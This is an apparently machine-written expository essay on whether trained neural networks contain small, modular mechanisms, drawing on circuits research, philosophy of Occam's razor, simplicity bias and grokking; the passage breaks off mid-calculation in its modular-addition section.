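# Are trained neural networks simple and modular inside? The minimality and modularity assumptions in interpretability

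## Trained networks, circuits and the two assumptions

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another, and that learns how to do this from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each of a thousand kinds of object. Engineers can read every number inside the network, but according to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, nobody really knows how modern large language models work internally. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out by taking trained networks apart and working out what the pieces do.

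Most interpretability work starts from the assumptions that the mechanism behind a given behaviour is small and that it can be divided into parts that can be understood separately. Both assumptions are disputed, and stating them exactly requires some technical terms.

### What a network contains

The basic unit is the neuron, a small calculation with only a loose kinship to a brain cell. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces any negative sum with zero:

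activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The result is the neuron's activation. An incoming number can raise the activation if its weight is positive and lower it if its weight is negative. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input.

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the input, the second takes the activations of the first, and so on up to the output. InceptionV1, an image classifier that early interpretability researchers used as a standard test case, has around 10,000 neurons, according to the online journal Distill.

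Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They begin as random numbers, and a procedure called gradient descent then adjusts them over many steps. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write the basic rule as

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, t is the step number, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are on the training examples. The gradient ∇L gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight grew a little, and η sets the size of the step. Each step moves all the weights at once, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step.

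In this basic form, the loss measures only errors, so it doesn't reward a mechanism for being short or for keeping its parts separate. Training might produce such mechanisms anyway, but that has to be tested by experiment. Researchers also have no design to consult. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown". A programmer who divides a program into subroutines knows that they exist, but researchers have to find out whether a trained network has parts at all.

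Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers read from this list and add to it. For each token, an attention head gives more or less weight to the other tokens it can read and brings over information from them. MLP layers process each token separately and contain the transformer's neurons. "MLP" can also mean a network made only of layers of neurons, which researchers often use for small experiments.

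### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this is a wheel". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers also use "feature" for the part of the network that carries this information. They borrow two terms from philosophy to separate these meanings. The wheel is the content, and the neuron that responds to wheels is the vehicle. A vehicle can also be a direction, meaning a weighted combination of several neurons in a layer.

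A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. The classic example comes from *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that set the programme for this line of research. It describes a neuron in one of the later layers of InceptionV1 that responds to cars and takes input from earlier neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. InceptionV1 applies the same weights all over the image, so the link between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The car neuron responds to windows at the top of its grid and wheels at the bottom, so its weights can be read as a rough description of a car.

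Much of the account's appeal was that it can be tested. Olah and colleagues argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict how editing its weights will change its behavior. If the description of the car circuit is right, swapping the grids of weights for windows and wheels should produce a neuron that responds to upside-down cars.

The essay presented what happened to the car feature one layer later as a case of superposition, in which a network packs features into neurons that mainly do something else. Cammarata withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026.

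The car circuit sits in the middle of the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition. It treats the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and connections as edges, and defines a circuit as any subgraph that contains at least one path from an input to an output. An investigator can run such a circuit alone, as if it were a complete network, and count how often its answers match those of the original. The car circuit can't be scored this way because it starts from wheel detectors and leaves out how they work.

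The parts of a transformer circuit are often attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) traced this ability in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, to a group of interacting heads. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), these heads detect the name that occurs twice, suppress it, and move the other name to the output.

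The usual way to check such an explanation is ablation, which means switching off a part of the network, or replacing its activity with something uninformative, and seeing how the output changes. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports a large-scale ablation of the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each MLP layer of that model contains many sub-networks called experts, and only a few of them run on any one token. The team switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations among the neurons in those experts on each pass, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The weakest activations belong to different neurons on different inputs, so this result does not show that nine in ten neurons are useless.

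Ablation shows that a behaviour depends on a part, but not what the part does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with songbirds. Briefly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once because the sudden change upsets downstream circuits, but the bird recovers its song after permanent damage to the same region. In neural networks, later components can partly compensate for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies from input to input. A small effect may therefore mean that the part was unused or that other components compensated for its loss.

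### Three speculative claims

Olah and colleagues based their programme on three claims that they called speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can rigorously study and understand. The third, which they named universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

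Olah and colleagues took the format from Theodor Schwann, who in 1839 made three claims about living cells. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even at the risk of being wrong. They acknowledged that they had only anecdotes to support universality, whereas their claim about features drew on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons.

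The programme relies on circuits being small and separable, although neither property is explicit in its three claims. The circuits in the essay are mostly small, often with fewer than a dozen features. The essay also expressed the hope that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a whole model's behaviour down into statements about circuits. That hope makes sense only if circuits keep their meaning when studied separately.

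### The two assumptions

Minimality is the assumption that a mechanism much smaller than the whole network explains a given behaviour. Méloux and colleagues list among the field's "key assumptions" that a simpler algorithm than the full network can explain its behaviour, and that a sparse subset of the network executes this algorithm. They cite supporting evidence rather than a result establishing this for trained networks in general, which suggests that no one has established it. In pruning studies, researchers delete connections from networks and find that many were dispensable. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task alone. Such work makes it plausible that a small network can perform the task, but leaves open whether the large network performs it in the same way.

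Their wording also combines two properties that can occur separately, the simplicity of an algorithm and the small number of neurons that run it. A simple algorithm might run on every neuron at once, so that no small subset executes it, and a handful of neurons might compute something that has no short description.

Whether a circuit is "much smaller" also depends on the measure. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9 per cent, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. The largest model's mechanism is more economical by share, but the number of neurons is what matters to a person who has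 to read the circuit.

Modularity is the assumption that the mechanism consists of parts that can be understood separately. In the car example, one can learn what the wheel detector does without knowing anything about the window detector, and that knowledge still applies when the wheel detector appears in another circuit. Simon and colleagues call this compositionality, the idea that complex computations arise from simpler, modular sub-mechanisms, and list it among the "core and often implicit assumptions" of interpretability research.

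The assumption does not specify what the parts are. Researchers have tried neurons, attention heads and directions, as well as the features of a second, sparser network trained to stand in for a piece of the first. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) traces this work. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of unit as a separate hypothesis, because a method that searches for neurons will report its results in terms of neurons.

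Neither assumption implies the other. Five neurons could produce a behaviour while influencing one another so heavily that none has a distinct function, and that mechanism would be minimal but not modular. A mechanism made of ten thousand independent detectors, one for each special case, would be modular but far from minimal.

### A rule of method or a claim about the network

Olah and colleagues offered their three claims both as empirical claims about what networks are like and as normative claims about how it is useful to understand them. Minimality and modularity also have both senses. Minimality can be a rule of method, a version of Occam's razor in which the investigator tries a small circuit first and adds parts only when it fails, or an empirical claim that the network's mechanism is small. Modularity can be a rule to study one part at a time or a claim that the parts work independently.

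The rule can be sensible even if the claim is false, partly because it makes the search feasible. A network with 100 components has about 10³⁰ possible subsets, far too many to test, but only 166,750 of them contain between one and three components. An investigator who starts with those can finish the search and learn from it even if it fails.

Hu and colleagues describe a case from neuroscience in which such a failure was useful. While a mouse waits to make a movement it has prepared, neurons in both halves of a motor area at the front of its brain hold activity that predicts the movement. The simplest account is that each half sustains its own activity. It predicts that briefly silencing one half should wipe out that half's part of the plan. When Li and colleagues (2016) did this, the activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both halves, it did not recover before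 the waiting period ended. Each half appears able to maintain the plan and restore the other. The simple account was wrong, but it made a definite prediction, and testing that prediction helped reveal that the halves back each other up.

An investigator who stops at the first small circuit that works and calls it the mechanism needs the claim to be true, because the rule justifies only the search. Papers often don't make clear whether they rely on the rule or the claim. *Position* (2026), an audit of the field's causal claims, notes that Wang and colleagues did not state whether their circuit for names covers every route by which the model gets the answer. A further difficulty is that many different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour perfectly, as Méloux and colleagues found in their small test networks.

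Some researchers treat simplicity only as a rule for choosing explanations. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes shorter descriptions an explicit, measurable goal for explanations. Williams and colleagues go further and reject the search for a network's one true decomposition. They would judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, so their approach would lose little if the network had no natural parts.

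Ayonrinde and Jaburi rely on the claim, or something close to it. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise to new examples. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. They may well be right, but that would not be evidence that the conjecture is true.

As claims about networks, minimality and modularity break down into six narrower ones, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched:

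- The function a network learns, meaning its overall mapping from inputs to outputs, has a short description.
- A small circuit explains each behaviour, with nothing superfluous in it and nothing missing.
- Only one explanation of a given behaviour is right, and the evidence can single it out.
- Each neuron or feature does one job.
- The parts form groups that one can remove or change without disturbing the rest.
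- Each ability has one mechanism, and not several that overlap or stand in for one another.

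## Why simplicity works as a guide in physics and less well in biology

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. It is named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, but the idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who held that nature does nothing in vain. The minimality assumption applies this principle to trained networks, and whether that is justified depends on why the principle works in other fields.

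Isaac Newton thought that Ockham's razor works because God made nature simple. The philosopher Elliott Sober has looked for justifications that don't need a designer. In a 2015 lecture for PBS Wisconsin, he set aside the answer that simple theories are beautiful and easy to remember, because those are facts about people. The hard problem is why a theory's simplicity should be relevant to what the world is like.

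In *The probabilistic turn*, a chapter of his book on Ockham's razor, Sober argues that two attempts to solve this problem with probability theory have succeeded. One uses Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses, and the other uses frequentist statistics, which does not.

### Flexible theories and thin predictions

A theory's probabilities for the possible outcomes of an experiment must add up to one, so a theory that allows many outcomes can give only a little probability to each. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) shows that this is enough to favor simple theories, even without a prior preference for them.

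Suppose that a rigid theory allows only two outcomes and gives each a probability of 1/2. A flexible rival allows a hundred outcomes, including those two, and gives each a probability of 1/100. If one of the two occurs, the evidence favours the rigid theory by

(1/2) ÷ (1/100) = 50 to 1

although both theories allowed for what happened. Any of the other 98 outcomes would have refuted the rigid theory. The statistician Harold Jeffreys worked out the general rule in the 1930s, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Ockham’s Razor with Polyhedral Dice*. The strength of the evidence is the range that the flexible theory allows divided by the range that the rigid one allows, which here is 100 divided by 2.

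This makes the rigid theory fifty times as probable as its rival only for someone who started with even odds, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence. Someone who had good reason to think the flexible theory a hundred times more probable would still favour it by two to one. In Sober's example, gremlins bowling in the attic would make a noise up there very likely, but hearing the noise is hardly a reason to believe in gremlins.

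MacKay shows how large this effect can be with the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which fits the rule "add 4" but also fits a cubic formula that gives −19.9 as the next number. He treats the two kinds of rule as equally likely at first and lets the numbers in each vary over a reasonable range. About one in ten thousand settings of the adding rule produces the sequence, compared with about one in 400 billion for the cubic, so the evidence favours the adding rule by forty million to one.

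The argument depends partly on the even starting odds, however. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* reports the philosopher Kevin Kelly's objection that such odds build in the bias towards simplicity that the argument was supposed to justify. In the example of the hundred outcomes, if we split the flexible theory into a hundred specific ones, each predicting a single outcome with certainty, one of them will predict whichever outcome occurs better than the rigid theory does. The rigid theory stays ahead only because the hundred theories share half of the starting probability, so each starts with 1/200.

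*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes parsimony by constraints, which means allowing few outcomes, from parsimony by components, which means having few parts. A theory can have the first without the second. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions. The Bayesian argument supports parsimony by constraints, whereas a minimal circuit is parsimonious by components. A researcher who tries every circuit of up to three components and reports whichever fits has tested a very flexible hypothesis, even if the reported circuit is small.

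### Extra parameters and noise

Sober's other justification concerns prediction. A parameter is a number that a model leaves open for the data to settle. A model with many parameters can fit the accidents of one sample, known as noise, which will not recur in the next. In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike proposed a formula that corrects for this:

estimated predictive accuracy = log P(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k

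The first term measures how well the model fits the data it was fitted to, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. With natural logarithms, adding a parameter improves the score only if it makes the data more than about 2.7 times as probable.

In his lecture Sober applied this to two fields of corn. Samples of 100 plants from each field have average heights of 56 and 52 inches. In one model the two fields have exactly the same average height, and in the other the averages can differ, with four inches as the best estimate of the difference. The second model fits the samples better and is almost certainly true, because two fields with thousands of plants each are very unlikely to have identical averages. The first model may still predict the next sample better. A simple model can therefore be worth using even when everyone knows it is false, so its predictive success is not evidence that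 the fields are simple.

How much weight simplicity deserves also depends on the goal. The Bayesian Information Criterion penalizes extra parameters more heavily than Akaike's formula does. With 200 plants, an extra parameter would have to make the data about 14 times as probable to be worth adding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that one way to reconcile the two formulas is to treat Akaike's as a guide to accurate prediction and the Bayesian one as a guide to probable truth. The second goal is the relevant one for a researcher who wants to know how a network actually works.

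Akaike's reasoning applies less strongly to networks because they contain so little noise. Running the same input twice gives essentially the same activations, and researchers can usually generate as many inputs as they need. A circuit fitted to a narrow set of prompts may still fail on others, but researchers can address that by testing more prompts, without having to prefer small circuits.

Even in ordinary statistics, more parameters do not always mean worse predictions. Dubova and colleagues describe an experiment that fitted curves of increasing complexity to noisy data from a cubic equation. A cubic curve predicted well and a curve of degree 20 predicted badly, as Akaike's reasoning would suggest, but a curve of degree 1,000 predicted well again. Statisticians call this double descent. It probably happens because the fitting procedure itself favours smooth curves.

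### Where physics gets its simplicity

A third justification for favoring simplicity depends on the subject, since there is sometimes reason to think that the thing being studied is itself simple. Sober came to this view gradually. According to Velasco's review of Sober's work, *Ockham's Razors*, Sober's first book in 1975 treated simplicity as the same virtue in every science, and his 1988 book argued against that. According to Steel's review, also titled *Ockham's Razors*, Sober's mature position is that arguments from parsimony always depend on empirical assumptions about the case in hand.

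Physics has many such assumptions. Wolfram observes in *Simplicity in scientific models* that often only the very simplest of the possible terms appear in a physical equation. Locality, symmetry and the separation of scales help to explain this.

Locality, symmetry and separation of scales each reduce the detail a theory needs, as a row of 1,000 identical atoms shows. If every pair of atoms could interact with its own strength, a theory of the row would need 499,500 numbers. Locality means that things directly affect only their immediate surroundings. If each atom interacts only with its neighbours, 999 links remain. Symmetry means that the laws stay the same under some change, such as a step along the row, so all the links have the same strength and one number covers them. Separation of scales means that large-scale behaviour depends on very few small-scale details. To work out how sound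 travels along the row, a physicist needs the mass of an atom and the stiffness of a link, and can ignore what happens inside the nucleus.

Physicists have tested these features independently, so they don't have to infer them from a preference for simple theories. The features also don't guarantee that there are few kinds of particles and forces. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicists early in the twentieth century thought that the atomic nucleus was made of protons and electrons, and that electromagnetism was the only force they needed to explain it. Later physicists had to add neutrons, neutrinos and two nuclear forces.

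### Crick's warning

Francis Crick, who discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson, called Occam's razor a useful tool in the physical sciences but "a very dangerous implement in biology". He thought it rash for biologists to take simplicity and elegance as a guide.

Crick thought simplicity works less well as a guide in biology because evolution produces complicated things by adding to what is already there. In *Elegance and beauty in scientific theories*, an interview recorded in 1993, he gives the copying of DNA as an example. The basic idea is simple and beautiful, since the two strands separate and each serves as a template for a new partner, but he calls the machinery that does it "baroque". Proteins have to unwind the helix. The cell then makes a short piece of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, attaches new DNA to the end of it, cuts the RNA out again and fills the gap. A biologist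 looking for the simplest process consistent with the basic idea would have had no reason to include the RNA.

Crick accepted that some things in biology are simple. He attributed the simplicity of the double helix to its age, since it dates from near the origin of life, when things had to be simple. *Occam's Razor in Molecular and Systems Biology* (Gross, 2019) discusses systems biologists with a similar worry to Crick's, who accuse traditional molecular biology of relying on the razor without justification.

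Yet biologists use the razor successfully when they reconstruct ancestry. Humans and monkeys both have tailbones. If they share an ancestor, tailbones need to have evolved only once, and if they don't, tailbones must have evolved at least twice. Sober argues that, under assumptions that are often plausible, the shared trait is evidence for the shared ancestor. Under other assumptions, a shared trait can be evidence against shared ancestry. If two people carry a gene that makes having children very unlikely, that similarity is evidence against their being siblings, because their parents would have had to have two children despite the low odds. The razor works for tailbones because biologists know a good deal about how animals inherit traits, but that knowledge is no reason to expect the machinery inside a cell to have few parts.

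### When complex models serve better

Dubova and colleagues conclude that simple and complex models should complement each other and that parsimony is not a universal guide. Simple models do well when reliable knowledge supports the simplification. For instance, there is little evidence that complex models predict reoffending better than models that use a few important variables. Complex models do better when scientists don't yet know what they can safely leave out, or when details they would like to ignore affect the result.

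The simplest model is easy to read, but it can mislead, because leaving out the wrong factor can reverse a conclusion. One demonstration looks at how the price of LEGO sets relates to the minimum age printed on the box. Sets for older children come out as more expensive, cheaper or no different in price, depending on whether the model includes factors such as the number and weight of the pieces.

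They also recommend starting with a complex model and compressing it later, which reverses the usual order. Psychologists did this with about 40 million moral decisions from an online experiment called the Moral Machine. They fitted a complex machine-learning model to the decisions, then used it to improve simpler theories of moral judgement. Compressed models can match the accuracy of the originals, and they often do better than simple models trained directly on the data.

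The strategy is attractive for interpretability, where the complex model already exists. A compressed model that predicts moral decisions well is enough if the aim is to understand those decisions. But it may reach the same answers as the complex model by different steps, so equal accuracy is not enough if the aim is to understand the complex model itself.

### Carrying the razor over to networks

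Set out in full, the argument for treating the smallest adequate circuit as the network's real mechanism runs like this:

1. Several circuits of different sizes reproduce a behaviour equally well.
2. If things of a certain kind tend to have simple mechanisms, then among explanations that fit equally well, the simplest is the most probable.
3. The mechanisms that training produces tend to have few parts.
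4. Therefore the smallest of these circuits is probably the one that the network uses.

Researchers can check how well the circuits fit by running them. The conditional in the second step is roughly what Bayes' theorem implies when small mechanisms start with a higher probability. That leaves the premise that training tends to produce mechanisms with few parts, which needs independent support. The Bayesian argument about flexible theories doesn't support it, because that argument favors theories that make precise predictions rather than theories with few parts. Akaike's argument doesn't either, because it can favor a simple model even when the thing being modeled is complicated.

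Neural networks are a poor match for the features that make physics simple, so the success of simple theories in physics gives little reason to expect networks to be simple. In a plain layered network, every neuron can take input from every neuron in the layer before, so there is nothing like locality. Some networks do have symmetries. InceptionV1 reuses its weights across an image, and a transformer uses the same weights for every token. Engineers built in these symmetries, which greatly reduce the number of separate weights but still leave millions or billions for training to set. Whether networks have a separation of scales is an open question.

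Wolfram also suggests that simplicity is often a reasonable assumption in mature technology, because parts that are complicated or hard to understand tend to disappear over time. This happens because people revise the design and prefer not to deal with such parts. Although neural networks are a human invention, their mechanisms are shaped by gradient descent, which doesn't remove a mechanism for being hard to understand.

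Simplicity's poor record as a guide in biology doesn't refute the premise, because gradient descent is not natural selection. Its success in physics can't establish the premise either, so the evidence has to come from studying networks themselves.

Researchers could often do without the premise if they were careful about what they concluded. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, distinguishes a razor of silence from a razor of denial. If cause A is enough to explain an event, a researcher using the razor of silence doesn't assert that B was also at work, while one using the razor of denial concludes that B was absent. A researcher who finds that five attention heads can produce a behaviour may reasonably say nothing about the other heads. Claiming that the others play no part is a denial, which the finding doesn't establish.

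### The objection from complex systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott think the premise is probably false. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they class AI models as complex systems, which have huge numbers of components, countless weak connections between them, and properties that appear only in the whole. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists try to explain a decision neuron by neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect that explaining AI models component by component will work.

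Their most concrete argument is about size. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind would take up less than a kilobyte, a compression of more than a billion to one. If such compression were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A short explanation would also leave out edge cases, the unusual inputs that no simple rule handles correctly, and these are often the risky ones.

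This is a good argument against a short explanation of a whole model, but a weaker one against a short explanation of a single behaviour. Nobody can compress a telephone directory into a paragraph, yet each entry fits on a line and the rule for finding it is easy to state. A large model might similarly contain a vast number of small mechanisms.

The point about edge cases applies to single behaviours too, and Hendrycks and Hiscott give an example. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months identifying the components that Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, used for one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components performed worse, so other parts of the model were presumably involved too. This is evidence that the components they found were not a full explanation, but it doesn't show whether a better explanation would have been small.

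Hendrycks and Hiscott rely on the subject-specific justification both to deny that networks are simple at the level of neurons and circuits and to expect more regularity at higher levels. They quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work "at the level of most invariances", and they favour representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons. In effect, they assume a separation of scales. Their evidence includes the finding that models often keep much of their overall behaviour after researchers remove entire layers. But redundancy between layers could produce the same result without any simple higher-level laws, and much of the rest of their case is analogy.

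### The ambitious reply

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. It does not mention Hendrycks and Hiscott, but it answers pessimism like theirs by pointing to progress. The circuit for names that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small has more than two dozen attention heads, with over 1,500 channels, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. The OpenAI team now explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. It also uses a somewhat stricter test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with its average activity over the model's whole range of training text.

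The team achieved this by training new models to be sparse, so that each part has few connections. The team therefore has a subject-specific reason to expect small circuits, but only in the models it trained this way. The essay acknowledges that this makes comparison with GPT-2 Small harder, and includes a guess that the methods will extend to existing models. Even in the sparse models, neurons and connections picked at random are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits.

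For ordinary networks, the essay's main reason to look for small mechanisms is that finding them would be useful. Future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working. Like the predictive justification, this argument favors explanations that carry over to new cases, but it doesn't depend on Akaike's argument about noise. The essay concedes that full understanding "might not even be possible".

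One commenter on the essay thought the goal was unattainable because the world is very detailed, AI systems inherit much of that detail, and no person can hold it all in mind. The commenter added that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes the answer wrong.

Neither side makes much use of the Bayesian argument, although interpretability researchers are well placed to do so. They could name a small circuit and predict how each ablation will change the output before running the tests. Most possible results would contradict these predictions, so if the predictions held, the evidence would favour that circuit over vaguer accounts, even for someone who doubts that trained networks are simple in general.

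## Whether training favours simple functions and simple mechanisms

The case for treating the smallest adequate circuit as the real one depends on whether training tends to produce mechanisms with few parts. Most of the evidence that networks favour simplicity is about the functions they compute. There is good evidence, at least in small networks, that they tend to learn functions with short descriptions, a tendency called simplicity bias. But a complicated mechanism can compute a simple function. Networks trained to do a kind of arithmetic allow an unusually direct test of whether simple functions come with simple mechanisms.

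### Why random networks compute simple functions

Many settings of a network's weights can produce the same function, and some functions have far more such settings than others. For instance, if the final neuron's bias is very negative, the network outputs "no" for every input, almost regardless of its other weights. A network that outputs "yes" for an irregular scatter of inputs and "no" for the rest needs many weights to have suitable values at once. Random weights therefore produce the constant function much more often than the irregular one.

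The general relationship is an upper limit:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here f is a function, meaning a complete table of inputs and their outputs, and P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes it. K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the table. The constants a and b depend on the kind of network but not on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper limit on P(f), so 20 extra bits lower it by a factor of about a million. The formula implies that complex functions are rare, but some simple functions can be rare too.

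No program can calculate K(f) for every function, so researchers approximate it. A common method is to write the function's outputs as a string of 0s and 1s and measure how much a standard compression algorithm shrinks it. This detects repetition but misses subtler patterns. For example, the binary digits of π look random to such an algorithm, although a short program can print them.

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this bias explains why networks do well on examples they haven't seen. Earlier studies had found the bias but couldn't vary it much, so some other property of networks might have explained their performance. The team used networks with tanh, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, because a wider spread of starting weights weakens the bias in these networks.

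Their main networks had ten layers and took seven yes-or-no values as input, which allows 128 inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. The team trained each network on 64 of the inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than chance. When the target function was simple, networks whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 did well, and those with a standard deviation of 8 did much worse. Both did badly on very complex targets.

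Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This wasn't enough to offset the number of complex functions, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this pattern in the networks with the stronger bias. If the probability falls even a little more slowly, complex functions are more likely overall because there are so many more of them.

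The team also predicted, without using gradient descent, how complex the learned functions would be. For each level of complexity, they multiplied the share of random networks at that level by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training data. The predictions closely resembled the results from trained networks. In this setting, then, the preference for simple functions comes mainly from the architecture and the starting weights, and training largely preserves it. Networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs also did worse when their starting weights were more spread out, but these networks were too large for the full calculation.

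Fink (2026), in *Why AI works*, offers a mathematical argument that doesn't involve training. He replaces neurons with randomly chosen logical rules. In the smallest case, two rules each take the inputs a and b, and a third rule takes their outputs. The three rules can be chosen in 4,096 ways but can produce only 16 functions. "Always true" arises in 680 of those ways, and "exactly one of a and b is true" in 168. Fink shows that this bias toward simple functions grows stronger as layers are added.

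Fink's measure of simplicity is crude because it depends only on how many of the possible inputs make the function true. The function that repeats a also arises in 168 ways, although it is simpler by ordinary standards than "exactly one of a and b". The bias also becomes useless in very deep networks. With six inputs and 243 layers, about 97 per cent of random networks give the same output for every input. In Mingard and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, extra layers helped push networks with widely spread weights away from simplicity. Fink shows that stacking random rules can produce a simplicity bias, but real networks may get theirs in a different way.

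### When the simple function is the wrong one

A preference for simple functions helps only if the target is simple, and it gives no advantage when averaged over all possible targets. Mingard and colleagues note that too strong a bias can make complex functions hard to find, citing Shah and colleagues' *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). Even when their own networks performed well, the function learned most often was typically simpler than the target.

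Simplicity bias can do harm when a shallow cue happens to fit the training data. Suppose nearly every cow in a collection of photographs is standing on grass. The rule "green background means cow" is much simpler than any description of a cow and gets almost all the training photographs right, but a network that learns it will fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Simplicity bias makes this mistake more likely because it favours short descriptions, whether or not they capture what the engineers wanted.

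### From a simple function to a simple mechanism

The formula for simplicity bias doesn't describe how a network computes its function. If anything, it is a reason to expect untidy mechanisms, because simple functions are common when a vast number of weight settings compute them. In the seven-input experiment, for example, some random networks give the same answer to every input. That function is as simple as possible, but the mechanism isn't simple, because each network still has more than ten thousand random weights.

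Training might still simplify the mechanism. The best-studied test is addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 plus 50 gives 37.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer with 512 neurons on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, it had memorised them but did badly on new pairs. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on new pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Power and colleagues first reported this late jump from memorising to solving new examples, called grokking, in 2022.

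The change inside the network was more gradual than the jump. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network would have done at each stage of training using only the components of the final mechanism. This score began to improve long before the jump. The general mechanism had been forming alongside the memorised answers, and the jump came as the memorised answers disappeared.

Their networks grokked only with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, or with a similar constraint. The memorised answers already gave almost no error on the training pairs, so the loss alone provided little reason to replace them. The general mechanism could fit the same pairs with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore favours economy in the size of the weights, but not in the number of parts.

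### How the network adds

The mechanism treats numbers as angles:

1. The network places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle 2πka/113, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. The whole number k is the frequency, or how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It adds the angles of the two inputs, x and y, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. Sums above 112 take care of themselves, because 150 and 37 have the same angle.
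3. It gives every candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer.
4. It does this for several frequencies and adds up the scores.

The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the evidence for this is stronger than for most explanations of a trained network. A formula using only waves at those frequencies explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Ablating any one of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, and ablating everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

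A single frequency would already rank the right answer first. Its lead over the nearest rival, however, would be only

1 − cos(2π/113) ≈ 0.0015

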